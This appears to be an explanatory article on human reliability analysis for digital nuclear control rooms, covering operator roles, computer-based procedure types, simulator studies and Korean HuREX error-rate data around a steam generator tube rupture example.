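# Human reliability analysis for computerized operator support in digital control rooms

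## Control rooms, operator support and human error estimates

Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies the human errors that matter to a plant's safety and estimates their probabilities. It is part of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models how equipment failures and human errors combine to cause accidents, and how often those accidents occur. Nuclear regulators use the results in licensing and other decisions. The oldest methods date back to reliability studies of military systems in the 1950s. Interest grew after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators misread the state of a reactor that was losing coolant.

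Most HRA methods were developed for control rooms with dials, switches and alarm tiles, but newer rooms use computer screens. In *HRA of digital control rooms*, a literature review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Porthin, Liinasuo and Kling (2016) concluded that most methods in common use predate these newer rooms and do not properly account for how they change an operator's work. Artificial intelligence may change that work again. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) recalls that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together, whereas regulators now discuss its use openly.

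### Who runs the plant

For a single reactor at power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at least two senior reactor operators, two reactor operators, two operators on the plant floor and a technical advisor within ten minutes of the control room. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual* (2013), a training text, describes how they divide the work. It covers boiling-water reactors, but the roles are not specific to them.

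The shift manager is responsible for the whole plant and declares any emergency. Under the shift manager, a unit supervisor commands one reactor unit and directs the two reactor operators at the panels. One, the operator at the controls, watches the main panels and makes routine adjustments. The other, the balance-of-plant operator, handles tests and anything else that would distract the first. Floor operators work valves and pumps outside the control room. The shift technical advisor, a post created after the Three Mile Island accident, gives the crew an independent assessment in abnormal conditions.

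Crews also check each other. The receiver of an order repeats it back, and the sender confirms that the receiver has understood. At most plants, a second qualified operator must agree before an operator uses almost any piece of equipment. These habits matter to HRA because an error that a colleague catches in time does no harm. *Challenges for Human Reliability Analysis in New Nuclear Power Plant Designs* (Bye, Julius and Boring, 2022) notes that an analyst may give credit for such recovery where there are good work practices, such as a second checker or a technical advisor who is independent enough of the crew.

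Other countries divide control room duties differently. In Spain, according to Foro Nuclear's *What is the process to obtain a nuclear operator license?* (2023), there is a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a room supervisor who coordinates the two, and a shift supervisor.

### From panels to screens

In an analog control room, each instrument and switch has a fixed place on a panel. There are hundreds of alarm tiles, and a horn sounds when one flashes. When an alarm is unexpected, the operator silences the horn, tells the supervisor, acknowledges the tile and opens its written response procedure. After a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown), so many tiles can light up that crews suspend this routine and judge for themselves which alarms matter until the rate becomes manageable.

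Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor that first went critical in December 2021, has a digital control room. *Human Factors Assessment of a new control room system* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes a standard crew of three: a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor, with a safety engineer on call for major malfunctions. Each crew member has eight screens, each of which can show any of a large number of predefined displays. Three wall-sized panels show everyone the state of the plant. Operators run the plant from their own screens using soft controls, meaning buttons and sliders that replace physical switches. A panel of conventional controls, some of them analog, is available if the computer system fails.

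In a digital control room, operators have to find the right display before they can read a value or move a valve, and this navigation competes with monitoring the plant. Porthin and colleagues cite research at Brookhaven National Laboratory which found that operators' attention shifted from the plant to the interface, and that under high workload they navigated less and so missed information they needed. Soft controls also change how familiar slips happen. An operator can select the wrong pump on the right display, or select it because the wrong display is open.

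Details of screen design also matter. When VTT validated one modernized control room, it recorded 801 discrepancies from good design practice. Porthin and colleagues report that reviewers later judged 484 of them capable of affecting human reliability. Of these, 343 concerned displays, and the largest single group (156) was ambiguous notation.

### The running example: a steam generator tube rupture

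In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water from the core (the primary side) flows under high pressure through thousands of thin tubes inside the steam generators. Water outside the tubes (the secondary side) boils, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive coolant leaks into the secondary side because the primary side is at higher pressure. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Advanced Manual* (1996) gives normal pressures of about 2,235 pounds per square inch on the primary side and 1,000 on the secondary. It also identifies tube failures as the most frequent of the major accidents that had happened at such reactors.

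The first signs are falling level and pressure in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates primary pressure, and radiation alarms on the secondary side. Pumps and heaters start automatically to make up the loss, and the reactor trips if they cannot keep up with the leak. In past events, the radiation alarms sounded at nearly the same time as the indications of low pressurizer level and generally allowed the earliest diagnosis.

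The crew must then identify the leaking steam generator and isolate it. samsinn-wikis' *Action class*, an unofficial reference page, lists the steps: close the valve on the steam line from that generator, close its feedwater valves, and watch the trends to confirm isolation worked. The leak continues after isolation because primary pressure is still higher than the pressure in the generator. To stop it, the crew must also cool the primary circuit, lower its pressure, and stop the safety injection pumps that keep refilling it.

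According to the NRC manual, a steam generator tube rupture requires substantial operator involvement early on, unlike other loss-of-coolant accidents. If the crew responds slowly, the steam generator may fill with water and release radioactive coolant to the environment through its safety and relief valves.

### What support systems do for the operator

An operator support system is any computer system that informs, guides or advises control-room operators. Design guidelines usually sort them by component (alarms, displays, procedures, controls). For HRA, it is more useful to sort them by the part of the operator's task they support, because that is where an error would occur. Bye divides the task into detection, diagnosis, action planning and action, and sees room for AI in all four phases.

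| Part of the task | In a tube rupture | Typical support |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice the falling pressurizer level and the radiation alarm | Alarm filtering, overview displays |
| Diagnose | Conclude that a tube has broken, and in which generator | A diagnostic aid that names the likely accident |
| Choose a response | Enter the right procedure and settle on the next step | A computer-based procedure that evaluates the logic of each step |
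| Act | Close the valves, cool down, lower the pressure | Soft controls, automatic sequences |

One product can cover several rows. A computer-based procedure may only show text on a screen, or it may also fetch the readings, check whether a condition is met and carry out the step.

Conventional control rooms mostly automated the first and last rows, gathering information and executing commands. Digital rooms can also automate the middle two. Bye and colleagues quote an earlier review that describes this as significant for human reliability, because operators typically still have to take over manually when the automation fails. Liinasuo and Porthin, whose analysis is summarized in the VTT review, judged that with a modern interface the computer does most of the diagnosis, so the usual split of an operator's task into diagnosis and execution no longer describes the job. They proposed that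 analysts examine four steps instead: detecting that there is an accident, applying the identification procedure on the safety display, selecting the displays for that accident, and carrying out the actions. Their evidence came from a single modernization project, and control rooms differ considerably in how much the computer decides.

Advice also differs in how it is produced, regardless of which row it belongs in. A rule-based system applies rules written by engineers, such as "if pressurizer level is falling and secondary radiation is high, indicate a tube rupture", which a reviewer can read and test. A machine-learning system derives the link between readings and diagnosis from examples, and may have no rule for a reviewer to read. Here, "AI advisor" means an operator support system whose advice comes from a machine-learning model and which leaves the decision to the operator.

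Bye also distinguishes large language models from other machine learning. Many trained algorithms will, to a certain extent, return the same output for the same input, so engineers can validate them much as they validate other software. Large language models can hallucinate, and their developers may be content with 94% correct answers, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. The two figures are not quite comparable, because an advisor does not operate the plant. How good it needs to be depends on what the crew does when the advice is wrong, which is a question for HRA. Bye tentatively suggests that AI may bring no new failure modes beyond those of automation in general, because what matters is the human's role in relation to the technology. If so, methods that start from the human could still be used. Bye bases this argument on how the methods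 are built and presents no experiment to test it.

### From a task to a probability

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The analyst starts from an event such as a steam generator tube rupture, then branches on whether the safety systems start and whether the crew isolates the generator in time. A failed human action that appears as a branch in this model is called a human failure event.

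A human failure event must be defined precisely enough that an observer could tell whether the crew failed. Liao, Morrow and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, used a leak of about 500 gallons per minute and gave the crew about three hours. They defined the event as failure to isolate the ruptured steam generator and hold pressure below the setpoint of its relief valve before that valve opened. Analysts can also divide the response into smaller events. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), which compares predictions with simulator runs, has separate events for identifying and isolating the generator, cooling down, lowering the pressure and stopping safety injection.

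The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task in a defined context. It is hard to estimate by counting failures in a simulator, because good crews rarely fail. Fourteen crews took part in the international study behind that comparison, and where none of them failed at a task, the data left a range for the HEP about three orders of magnitude wide. Analysts therefore need a method that estimates the HEP from something other than failure counts.

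A common way is to take a basic probability for the type of task or failure and adjust it for the context. A performance-influencing factor (PIF) is a feature of the context that makes error more or less likely, such as time pressure, training or the quality of the displays. Older methods call it a performance shaping factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the basic probability of failing to identify the ruptured generator is 0.002. In this scenario the secondary radiation readings have failed, and the analyst gives that a weight of 10. The crew has recently practised the case, which earns a weight of 0.5. Then:

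HEP = 0.002 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.01

If a tube rupture occurs once in 200 reactor-years and the crew fails to identify it with probability 0.01, an unidentified rupture occurs once in 20,000 reactor-years (0.005 × 0.01). Without the two adjustments, the estimate would be once in 100,000 reactor-years.

The arithmetic is easy, but analysts make mistakes in assigning the weights. Multiplying the weights assumes that each factor has a separate effect. In practice the factors overlap, so a poor display might be counted again as "complexity". Experienced people also double-count. In the test by Liao and colleagues, one team counted the effect of missing cues under two failure modes and got a higher HEP for that event than the other teams did.

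Boring (2014) separates internal performance influencing factors (PIFs), such as stress or the experience of high workload, from external ones, such as the interface and the procedures (*Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*). He expects internal factors to carry over between technologies, because high workload should affect a person in much the same way whether dials or screens cause it. External factors may not carry over, so their weights need new evidence.

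### Three generations of methods

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), published in its standard form in 1983, is the best-known first-generation method. The analyst splits a job into small activities, such as reading a meter or operating a switch, and looks up an error probability for each in a table. The tables reflect the control rooms of the time. Boring notes that the table for misreading displays has seven entries for analog meters and one for digital indicators. The handbook warns that it has no estimates for computer-based displays and controls, but analysts continued to apply its numbers to them.

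Critics objected that the early methods concentrated on errors of omission (failing to do a required act) and did little to address errors of commission (doing a wrong act), which often begin with a misunderstanding of the plant's condition. Second-generation methods from the 1990s focused on why people err. In the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), analysts assign each activity to one or two of four cognitive functions (observation, interpretation, planning and execution) and then select a likely failure in those functions. Analysts using A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA) look for error-forcing contexts, which are combinations of plant conditions and human factors that make an unsafe act likely.

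The division of methods into generations is loose. In *A Comparison of Two Cognition-driven Human Reliability Analysis Processes*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2014) note that first-generation methods also took account of working conditions, and that SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, appeared after ATHEANA. They prefer to sort methods by whether the basic probability comes from the task (THERP), the context (ATHEANA) or the cognition behind the task (CREAM and IDHEAS).

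IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, is the NRC's more recent family of methods. It describes a task through five macrocognitive functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork. A cognitive failure mode is the failure of a function the task requires. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) presents the version for general use in risk assessments, which estimates HEPs from these failure modes and the PIFs that affect them.

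One reason for developing IDHEAS was that analysts kept reaching different answers. Liao and colleagues had four teams of analysts, and a fifth from the project itself, try an earlier version. Every team rated the standard tube rupture as the easiest of five events, but their HEPs for it spanned about two orders of magnitude, partly because one team took seriously a failure mode that the others thought unlikely. Liao and colleagues called the results preliminary.

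A cognitive starting point is attractive for digital rooms because operators must still detect, understand and decide, whereas a table entry for reading an analog meter no longer applies once the meter is removed. Bye and colleagues accordingly hold that the failure modes in IDHEAS-ECA are the same for analog and digital rooms. Even if they are right, the probabilities of those failures may differ. A crew could be more or less likely to misunderstand the plant when it sees filtered alarms on a screen than when it sees a wall of alarm tiles, and finding out requires data from crews who work with such screens.

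## Computer-based procedures and the tasks they leave to operators

Nuclear operators work from procedures in normal operation and emergencies, and plants expect them to follow each step as written. *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures* (Hall, Boring and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1995 NRC report which found that problems with following paper procedures contributed to most reportable events. Operators had trouble finding the right procedure, following several nested ones under stress, and dividing their attention. Computer-based procedures may take over some of this work.

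IEEE 1786, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, distinguishes three types of computer-based procedures. Type 1 shows the text of the procedure. Type 2 also reads live plant data and evaluates the logic of each step. Type 3 adds controls inside the procedure and can carry out sequences of steps automatically.

### One step at three levels

Suppose a steam generator tube has ruptured and the crew reaches this simplified step: "If radiation on any steam line is above its limit, or the level in any steam generator is rising while its feedwater valve is closed, close that generator's steam line valve and go to step 5. Otherwise, go to step 12."

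With Type 1, the operator reads the step on a screen and does everything else much as with paper. The operator finds the radiation and level readings for each generator on other displays, compares them with the limits, and works out whether either condition holds. The operator then finds the right valve, closes it, checks that it has closed and moves on to step 5. The software may provide links between procedures or mark the current step.

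A Type 2 system shows the readings beside the text and works out the result, for example that the condition holds for generator B. The operator reads this result and judges whether to believe it, perhaps by comparing it with another instrument. The operator still closes the valve, because a Type 2 system can link to soft controls but cannot send commands. The operator then confirms the move to step 5. The system can also monitor a condition that applies over many steps, which a crew using paper has to remember.

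With Type 3, the procedure step includes the valve control, or the computer closes the steam line and feedwater valves in one automatic sequence. The operator decides whether to start the sequence, watches it, confirms that the valves have closed and takes over if it stops. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) explains that the standard allows automatic sequences only if they need little oversight and operators have the training and procedures to carry them out by hand.

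### Errors that each level removes and adds

Skipping a step, a simple error of omission, is less likely when a marker shows which steps are complete, but it can still happen. *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2024) lists skipped steps and steps done out of order among the errors that operators make with computerized procedures, and attributes them to poor interface design and unclear flow.

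A single written step can also require several actions on the screen. In *AutoGraph*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) mapped written steps onto the displays and buttons of a reactor simulator and flagged each step that required several actions in a row. An operator could perform the first action, mark the step complete and forget the rest. Their software can also carry out the whole sequence itself, which would prevent that slip but leave the operator supervising.

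A wrong transition takes the crew to the wrong step or procedure. *Dynamic Human Error Simulation of Work as Done* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure with a button that leads to the next step according to live plant data. An operator who uses the button cannot make a wrong transition. However, the button makes other errors in following the procedure harder to identify, and the operator no longer needs to keep track of the procedure's logic. That becomes a problem if the crew later has to choose the transitions itself.

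Ulrich and colleagues analysed logs from students using computer-based procedures and found the usual division of errors into omission and commission too coarse. They added errors of sequence, as well as discretionary acts and omissions, where an operator departs from the procedure in a way that suits the state of the plant. In an earlier simulator study that Fernandes and colleagues describe, 67% of the crews' conscious departures from the procedure had positive consequences, so an analyst who counted every departure as an error would overstate the error rate.

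When a computer evaluates procedure steps automatically, operators can accept a step that it has evaluated wrongly, an error that cannot occur with paper procedures. Fernandes and colleagues summarize a 2018 simulator study in which Taylor and colleagues examined the procedure system for the AP1000, a recent reactor design with a digital control room. Operators always checked the steps themselves, whatever the system indicated, but they sometimes missed wrong indications. A wrong indication may be especially hard to notice when it matches what the operator expects.

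For HRA, this error has two parts:

P(wrong result accepted) = P(wrong evaluation) × P(crew accepts it)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the computer evaluates one step in 10,000 wrongly and that crews accept 30% of the wrong results. Crews would then accept a wrong result in 3 of every 100,000 steps. Simulator studies with deliberate faults can help estimate how often crews accept wrong results. The computer's error rate has to come from tests of the software and from the failure rates of the sensors that supply its data.

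Automatic sequences create a different problem because the operator mostly watches, and people find it hard to supervise a machine for long periods. *Situation awareness and trust in computer-based procedures in nuclear power plant operations*, a paper from the reactor vendor AREVA, states that operators' trust in automated procedures can affect their situation awareness, meaning their knowledge of the plant's state.

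Fernandes and colleagues summarize interviews and tests on turbine automation at Nordic plants, with 19 participants from five control rooms. A typical automatic procedure for starting or stopping a turbine has 50 to 70 sub-steps. The automation sometimes surprised operators when they switched from manual to automatic operation, and they had difficulty working out what to do when a sequence stopped partway. How much of its progress the system displays presumably affects these difficulties.

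If the whole procedure system fails, the crew must switch to the control room's backup paper copies. The switch is easiest from Type 1, because the crew has been reading and judging for itself. A crew used to Type 2 or Type 3 has to find its place, take over any conditions the computer was watching and start evaluating the logic again. After the place marker or the whole system failed, some participants in the AP1000 study struggled to recall which step they had reached. An analyst who credits the paper backup therefore needs an HEP for a crew that switches to paper after the system fails, which may well be higher than the HEP for a crew that started on paper.

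### Comparing the three types on a simulator

Hall and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare all three types. They used Rancor, a simplified plant simulator that novices can learn to operate. They randomly assigned 27 people to Type 1 (10 people), Type 2 (8) or Type 3 (9). All but two came from an intern programme at Idaho National Laboratory, and 19 had no experience of nuclear operations. After a training video and a few minutes of practice, each participant ran two scenarios three times each. In one they started up the reactor, and in the other they diagnosed a loss of feedwater and then shut the reactor down.

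| Average result | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, 10-point scale | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 | Type 1 higher than both others |
| Situation awareness score | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 | None over both scenarios |
| Startup: revenue from power (dollars) | 35,072 | 124,141 | 85,608 | Type 2 higher than Type 1 |
| Startup: time (seconds) | 545 | 543 | 516 | None |
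| Loss of feedwater: actions performed | 54.3 | 39.4 | 33.9 | Type 1 higher than Type 3 |
| Loss of feedwater: time (seconds) | 540 | 535 | 493 | None |

Participants using Type 1 more often failed to complete the scenario, mainly in the startup. Those using Type 2 tripped the plant least often, and in the startup they reported better situation awareness than those using Type 3. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may suit control rooms best because it supplies information and logic but leaves the controls to the operator.

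The awareness score adds participants' own ratings of their understanding of the situation and the attention they had available, then subtracts their rating of the demand on their attention. A system that only makes the task less demanding will therefore raise the score, even if the operator understands the plant no better. Lower demand cannot easily explain why Type 2 scored higher than Type 3 in the startup, because Type 3 had the lower average workload. Participants with Type 3 probably understood less of what was happening or gave it less attention.

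Still, the evidence for a sweet spot is weak. The analysis treats each person's three trials as separate observations, so ten people supply 30 data points and the differences look more certain than they are. Hall and colleagues call the findings preliminary because the sample was small and consisted of novices on a simplified plant. They also ran no trials with a faulty procedure system, so the study compares the three types only when they work. The workload result is more convincing because Type 1 was more demanding than both others and the pattern was similar in the two scenarios.

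### Awareness and communication in a crew

Hall's participants worked alone, whereas Huang's master's thesis (2010), *The Effects of Computer-Based Procedures on Team Communication and Performance*, used videos and questionnaires to study the three-person teams that run a control room in Taiwan. With computer-based procedures, teams communicated less while making decisions, spent less time searching and had higher situation awareness. The procedures had no statistically significant effect on team performance. Huang also co-authored the journal article by Lin, Hsieh and colleagues (2016), *The impact of computer-based procedures on team performance, communication, and situation awareness*, which addresses the same outcomes.

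Less communication may mean that operators no longer have to ask each other for readings, but it could also mean that they check each other less, which would make it harder to recover from errors. Huang's result is compatible with both. Huang also measured awareness with a version of the rating scale that Hall and colleagues used, so part of the improvement may reflect an easier search for information rather than a better understanding of the plant.

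None of this gives an error probability for a procedure step. Programmes such as Korea's HuREX, which collects data on operator performance in digital simulators, are more likely to provide one.

### Procedures that adapt to the situation

A Type 3 procedure does not have to automate the same steps every time. Adaptive automation changes the computer's share of the work during a task. According to an NRC review, poor task performance or high operator workload, for example, can trigger a change. Advocates hope adaptive automation will reduce the loss of awareness, the complacency and the decline in manual skills that often come with high automation.

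The Halden project, an international research programme based in Norway, has tried a simple version with operators. Fernandes and colleagues describe the trials, which Bisio and Bloch reported in 2023. The tool carried out most of a standard operating procedure, coped with minor deviations and stopped when a disturbance interfered. In the first sessions, each operator also had a paper copy of the procedure. Most first checked the tool against the paper, then put the paper aside once the tool had performed as expected. In later sessions, operators first got to know the tool as a group, and did not use the paper at all when using the tool alone.

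Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as trust building up more quickly. For an HRA analyst, it also means that operators stopped using an independent check, whether or not their trust was justified. Operators liked the automation for long sequences in normal conditions but tended to take back control in more critical ones. The sessions were exploratory and did not measure whether adaptation made errors less frequent.

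Adaptive procedures also complicate the PRA model because either the crew or the computer may perform an action that the model treats as the crew's, depending on conditions at the time. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that analysts could first assume that operators do everything, then add variants in which control passes to the computer. There could be many variants. If either the crew or the computer can perform each of ten steps, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways to divide the work, though a real design would allow far fewer. Fernandes and colleagues consider it even harder to find out how awareness and workload differ between an operator who performs most of the steps and one who only monitors them.

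### When the procedure and the interface do not match

All three types depend on a match between the procedure and what the operator sees on the displays. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this mutual dependence interface-procedure coupling in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*. In a coupled failure, a flaw in the interface causes or worsens a departure from the procedure. In one case, an operator took an "O" symbol to mean that a valve was closed when it meant open, and carried out the wrong step. In another, the procedure used an outdated equipment designation, and the operator had to search among cabinets that looked alike.

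Xiao and colleagues analysed 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025. Procedural problems occurred in 19 of the 22 events with an interface problem (86%) and in 27 of the 37 without one (73%). The odds of a procedural problem were 2.35 times as high when there was an interface problem (19 to 3, against 27 to 10). The paper's abstract presents this as interface involvement more than doubling the likelihood, but the ratio compares odds, not likelihoods, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

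Their machine-learning analysis adds little support. The model correctly identified whether an event was procedure-related 68% of the time, but 78% of the events were procedure-related, so always answering "yes" would have been correct more often. The data also exclude occasions when operators encountered the same flaws and nothing happened, because only events were reported, so the data cannot be used to estimate an HEP.

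Xiao and colleagues followed up with an experiment in which six graduate students made 518 checks of plant readings on a simulator. The tasks included deliberate traps, such as systems with similar names and readings spread over several windows. The students made 22 errors (4.2%), six of which were confusions, mainly between similar names or codes. All five scenarios contained the traps, so the experiment cannot show how much they raised the error rate.

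The cases make the mechanism believable, though its size is unknown. An HRA that multiplies separate weights for the interface and the procedure would miss it. Xiao and colleagues propose treating the combination as a PIF in its own right. More automation would change who links the procedure text to the right display. With Type 1 procedures, each operator does this. With Type 2 and Type 3, engineers do much of it in advance, so one wrong link could mislead every crew that uses the step.

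### Which findings depend on fixed logic

An ordinary computer-based procedure is rule-based, so engineers can test each branch before the procedure goes into use, and an operator can repeat its evaluations using the readings on the screen. Both may be impossible with an AI advisor, so some of these findings may not apply to it.

The removal of wrong transitions is the clearest example, because the button that Ulrich and colleagues describe keeps operators on the right path only if its logic is right. A button that led to a learned suggestion could itself cause a wrong transition. The workload savings in Hall's experiment may not carry over either. They arose with procedures that evaluated steps for the participants, and an operator who had to check advice without a stated rule might spend more effort checking it than it saved.

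Learned advice could also change both how often the computer is wrong and how often crews accept its errors. If an advisor were wrong once in 50 steps and crews still accepted 30% of its errors, they would accept a wrong result in 6 of every 1,000 steps, 200 times as often as in the earlier example. These numbers are again invented, and the 30% might not stay the same, because operators using a conventional procedure can compare the computer's result with the condition written in the step, while learned advice may not include such a condition.

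The growth of trust at Halden is harder to generalize to learned models. When a tool with fixed rules handles a step correctly, that is good evidence it will do so again under the same conditions. A learned model may perform well on routine steps but fail in a plant state missing from its training examples, so an operator who tests it on routine steps may learn little about how it would perform in an emergency.

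Other problems depend less on how the computer reaches its result. Operators can lose their place or their awareness of the plant whenever a machine does the work for them, and they can confuse two similar labels whatever the source of the advice. These problems probably carry over to AI advisors, although none of these studies tested one.

Fixed rules also do not guarantee that the advice fits the situation or that the crew can follow it. France's four N4 reactors, which started operating in the late 1990s, have a system that selects the emergency procedure based on the state of the plant. Fernandes and colleagues describe a May 1998 incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in which operators chose actions that the procedure did not call for and lost time because they had to work outside the system. Crews at these reactors also had trouble understanding the logic of the procedures and tended to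 accept the system's recommendation when in doubt.

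## Measured error rates in analog and digital control rooms

An HEP measured in a simulator is the number of times operators failed at a kind of task divided by the number of times they had to do it. If crews check an indicator 9,572 times and get it wrong 19 times, the HEP is 19/9,572, or about 0.002. It is difficult to decide what counts as one task and what counts as an error, and two research groups that decide differently will get different HEPs from the same crews.

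### What HuREX counts as an error

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction) to make these decisions consistently. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) describe it in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*, written for the NRC, which wanted data from fully digital control rooms to update the numbers in IDHEAS-ECA.

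HuREX analysts divide a crew's work into 22 types of small task. In a steam generator tube rupture, these types include checking whether a valve is closed, working out which generator is leaking, moving from one procedure step to the next, directing a colleague to operate a valve, closing a feedwater valve, and cooling the reactor down with the bypass valves. Each time the crew has to do one of these tasks, the analyst records an opportunity for error. The task types come from the wording of the procedures, so they stay the same whether the crew works with dials or screens.

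In HuREX, analysts first treat a departure from the procedure as a candidate error. Kim, Park and Presley explain in *Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis* that analysts count it as an error only if it is linked to one of three outcomes: someone operated a component wrongly, the crew made a wrong move in the procedure, or someone outside the control room received a wrong communication. For example, analysts record no error if an operator opens the wrong display, notices, and switches to the right one, but they do record one if the operator closes a valve on the wrong display.

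This suits a risk assessment, which concerns harm to the plant. It also means that a HuREX error rate is lower than the overall rate of operator slips.

### Error rates on the APR1400 simulator

The APR1400 is a Korean pressurized-water reactor with a fully digital control room. Operators use soft controls and computerized procedures, with four or five screens each and a large shared display. The Korean institute collected 165 records of regular training sessions on its simulators between 2017 and 2019. Licensed crews handled 20 scenarios, and 37 of the runs involved a tube rupture. The secondary radiation detectors also failed in 11 of those 37 runs, and the computerized procedure system failed in another 11.

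Kim and colleagues report 27 errors of commission and no errors of omission in 22,792 detection and monitoring tasks, or about one error per 840 tasks. Nineteen of the 27 involved checking the state of an indicator. Many of the errors occurred early in an emergency, when operators had many tasks to perform while still working out what had happened.

The other kinds of task had higher error rates. The number of response-planning tasks in this table is the total of 44,568 tasks given by Park and Kim in *Can we directly apply existing human reliability data* minus the tasks in the other three rows.

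| Kind of task | Tasks | Errors | Errors per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 22,792 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Interpreting the situation | 213 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Planning and directing the response | 17,792 | 146 | 8.2 |
| Carrying out actions | 3,771 | 77 | 20.4 |
| All | 44,568 | 251 | 5.6 |

Within each row, some tasks are much harder than others. Kim and colleagues estimate base HEPs, before any adjustment for context:

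| Task | Base HEP | About one error in |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a procedure step | 0.000778 | 1,290 |
| Transferring to another step | 0.0216 | 46 |
| Simple manipulation, such as closing a valve | 0.00535 | 190 |
| Dynamic manipulation, such as a controlled cooldown | 0.0344 | 29 |

These base HEPs are lower than the raw error rates. Crews made 37 errors in 2,762 simple manipulations, a rate of 0.013, which is two and a half times the base HEP. The raw rate is probably higher because some runs had adverse conditions, whose effects a base HEP is meant to exclude. An analyst who used the raw rate as a base HEP and then added a weight for stress or a poor procedure would count the effects of those conditions twice.

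The HEP for a small task also differs from that for a human failure event. Isolating a ruptured steam generator might require three simple valve operations. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − 0.00535)³, or about 0.016. The chance of failing to isolate the generator through such a slip is lower, because the crew may notice and correct it in time. The crew could also fail by choosing the wrong generator, which this calculation leaves out.

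Kim and colleagues found no execution errors caused by screen navigation, although earlier research had led them to expect some. They offer three reasons. HuREX does not count the selection of a wrong screen if the operator soon corrects it. The crews had trained on this system, whereas many earlier experiments with soft controls used students. And operators can reach any APR1400 display from the main screen in one or two moves. Only the second and third reasons would make navigation safer, because the first concerns how errors are counted. Analysts should therefore be careful about applying the result to control rooms with deeper menus or less practised crews.

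### Comparing error rates between rooms

The Korean institute had earlier used HuREX on analog simulators, so the digital results can be compared with them directly. Park and Kim report 129 errors in 10,768 tasks in the analog rooms and 251 in 44,568 in the digital ones. The digital rate was 5.6 errors per 1,000 tasks, a little under half the analog rate of 12.0.

This difference could have arisen because the digital crews had a larger share of easy tasks. The counts in Park and colleagues allow a partial check. In tasks of planning and directing the response, analog crews made 84 errors in 5,186 tasks (16.2 per 1,000), compared with 8.2 per 1,000 for digital crews. For all other tasks, the rates were 8.1 per 1,000 in the analog rooms and 3.9 in the digital rooms. The digital rate was about half the analog rate in both groups of tasks, so the balance between planning and other work does not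 explain the difference, although the mix of tasks within each group might.

Park and Kim also compare eight information-gathering tasks one by one:

| Task | Change in HEP from analog to digital |
|---|---|
| Verifying an alarm | −67% |
| Verifying the state of an indicator | +300% |
| Combining several pieces of information | −63% |
| Reading a value | −82% |
| Comparing a value with a limit | −99% |
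| Comparing values on a graph | −96% |
| Checking for an abnormal value | −88% |
| Judging a trend | −89% |

Seven of the eight HEPs were lower in the digital room. The HEP for checking an indicator, such as whether a valve is open or closed, was higher. Park and Kim describe it as three times higher, but by their formula an increase of 300% makes it four times as high. They don't explain the increase. Confusing symbols are one possible cause. An operator at a Chinese plant, for example, misread the symbol "O" as "closed".

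That increase may well be an artefact of small numbers. The digital HEP for checking an indicator is about 0.002, so the analog one would have been about 0.0005. Only about 5,600 of the analog tasks were something other than planning and directing the response. Even if all of them had been indicator checks, that rate would mean about three errors, and one or two more would have removed much of the difference.

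Park and Kim conclude that analysts need separate data for digital control rooms. This is a reasonable precaution, because HEPs that differ by factors of three to a hundred should not be used interchangeably. But the data do not show that the screens caused the differences, because several other things also changed between the two data sets.

The analog simulators copied Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants built in the 1980s, while the digital data come only from the APR1400. The plants therefore differ in their systems and procedures as well as their displays, and a clearer procedure would lower the error rate in either kind of control room. Kim and colleagues found that the clarity of labels and instructions significantly affected errors in the APR1400 data. They believe procedure quality matters more there because crews relied more closely on the wording.

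Of the 165 digital records, 58 were of abnormal events, such as a leaking drain valve, which usually put less pressure on the crew than accidents do. If the analog sessions included a larger share of accidents, their crews would have made more errors for that reason alone. A fair comparison would use matching scenarios, such as tube ruptures in both analog and digital control rooms.

The Korean comparison is strong on training. Licensed operators in both campaigns worked on simulators of their own plants, so none of them faced an unfamiliar interface.

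Both campaigns used the HuREX definition of error, which removes the most obvious source of bias, but the same definition can affect the two rooms differently. HuREX does not count brief visits to the wrong display, which can only happen in a digital room. This exclusion lowers the measured error rate for digital rooms. Computer logs have the opposite effect, because a digital simulator records which displays the operator opened and which procedure steps the operator marked complete, so analysts have more chances to spot an error. The size of either effect is unknown.

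**Observation time.** Most APR1400 recordings lasted between 3 and 40 minutes. In the tube rupture event that Liao's analysts studied, the crew had about three hours. Short recordings mostly cover the busy first phase and can miss errors made later, while the crew cools and depressurizes the reactor. They also end before some errors are corrected.

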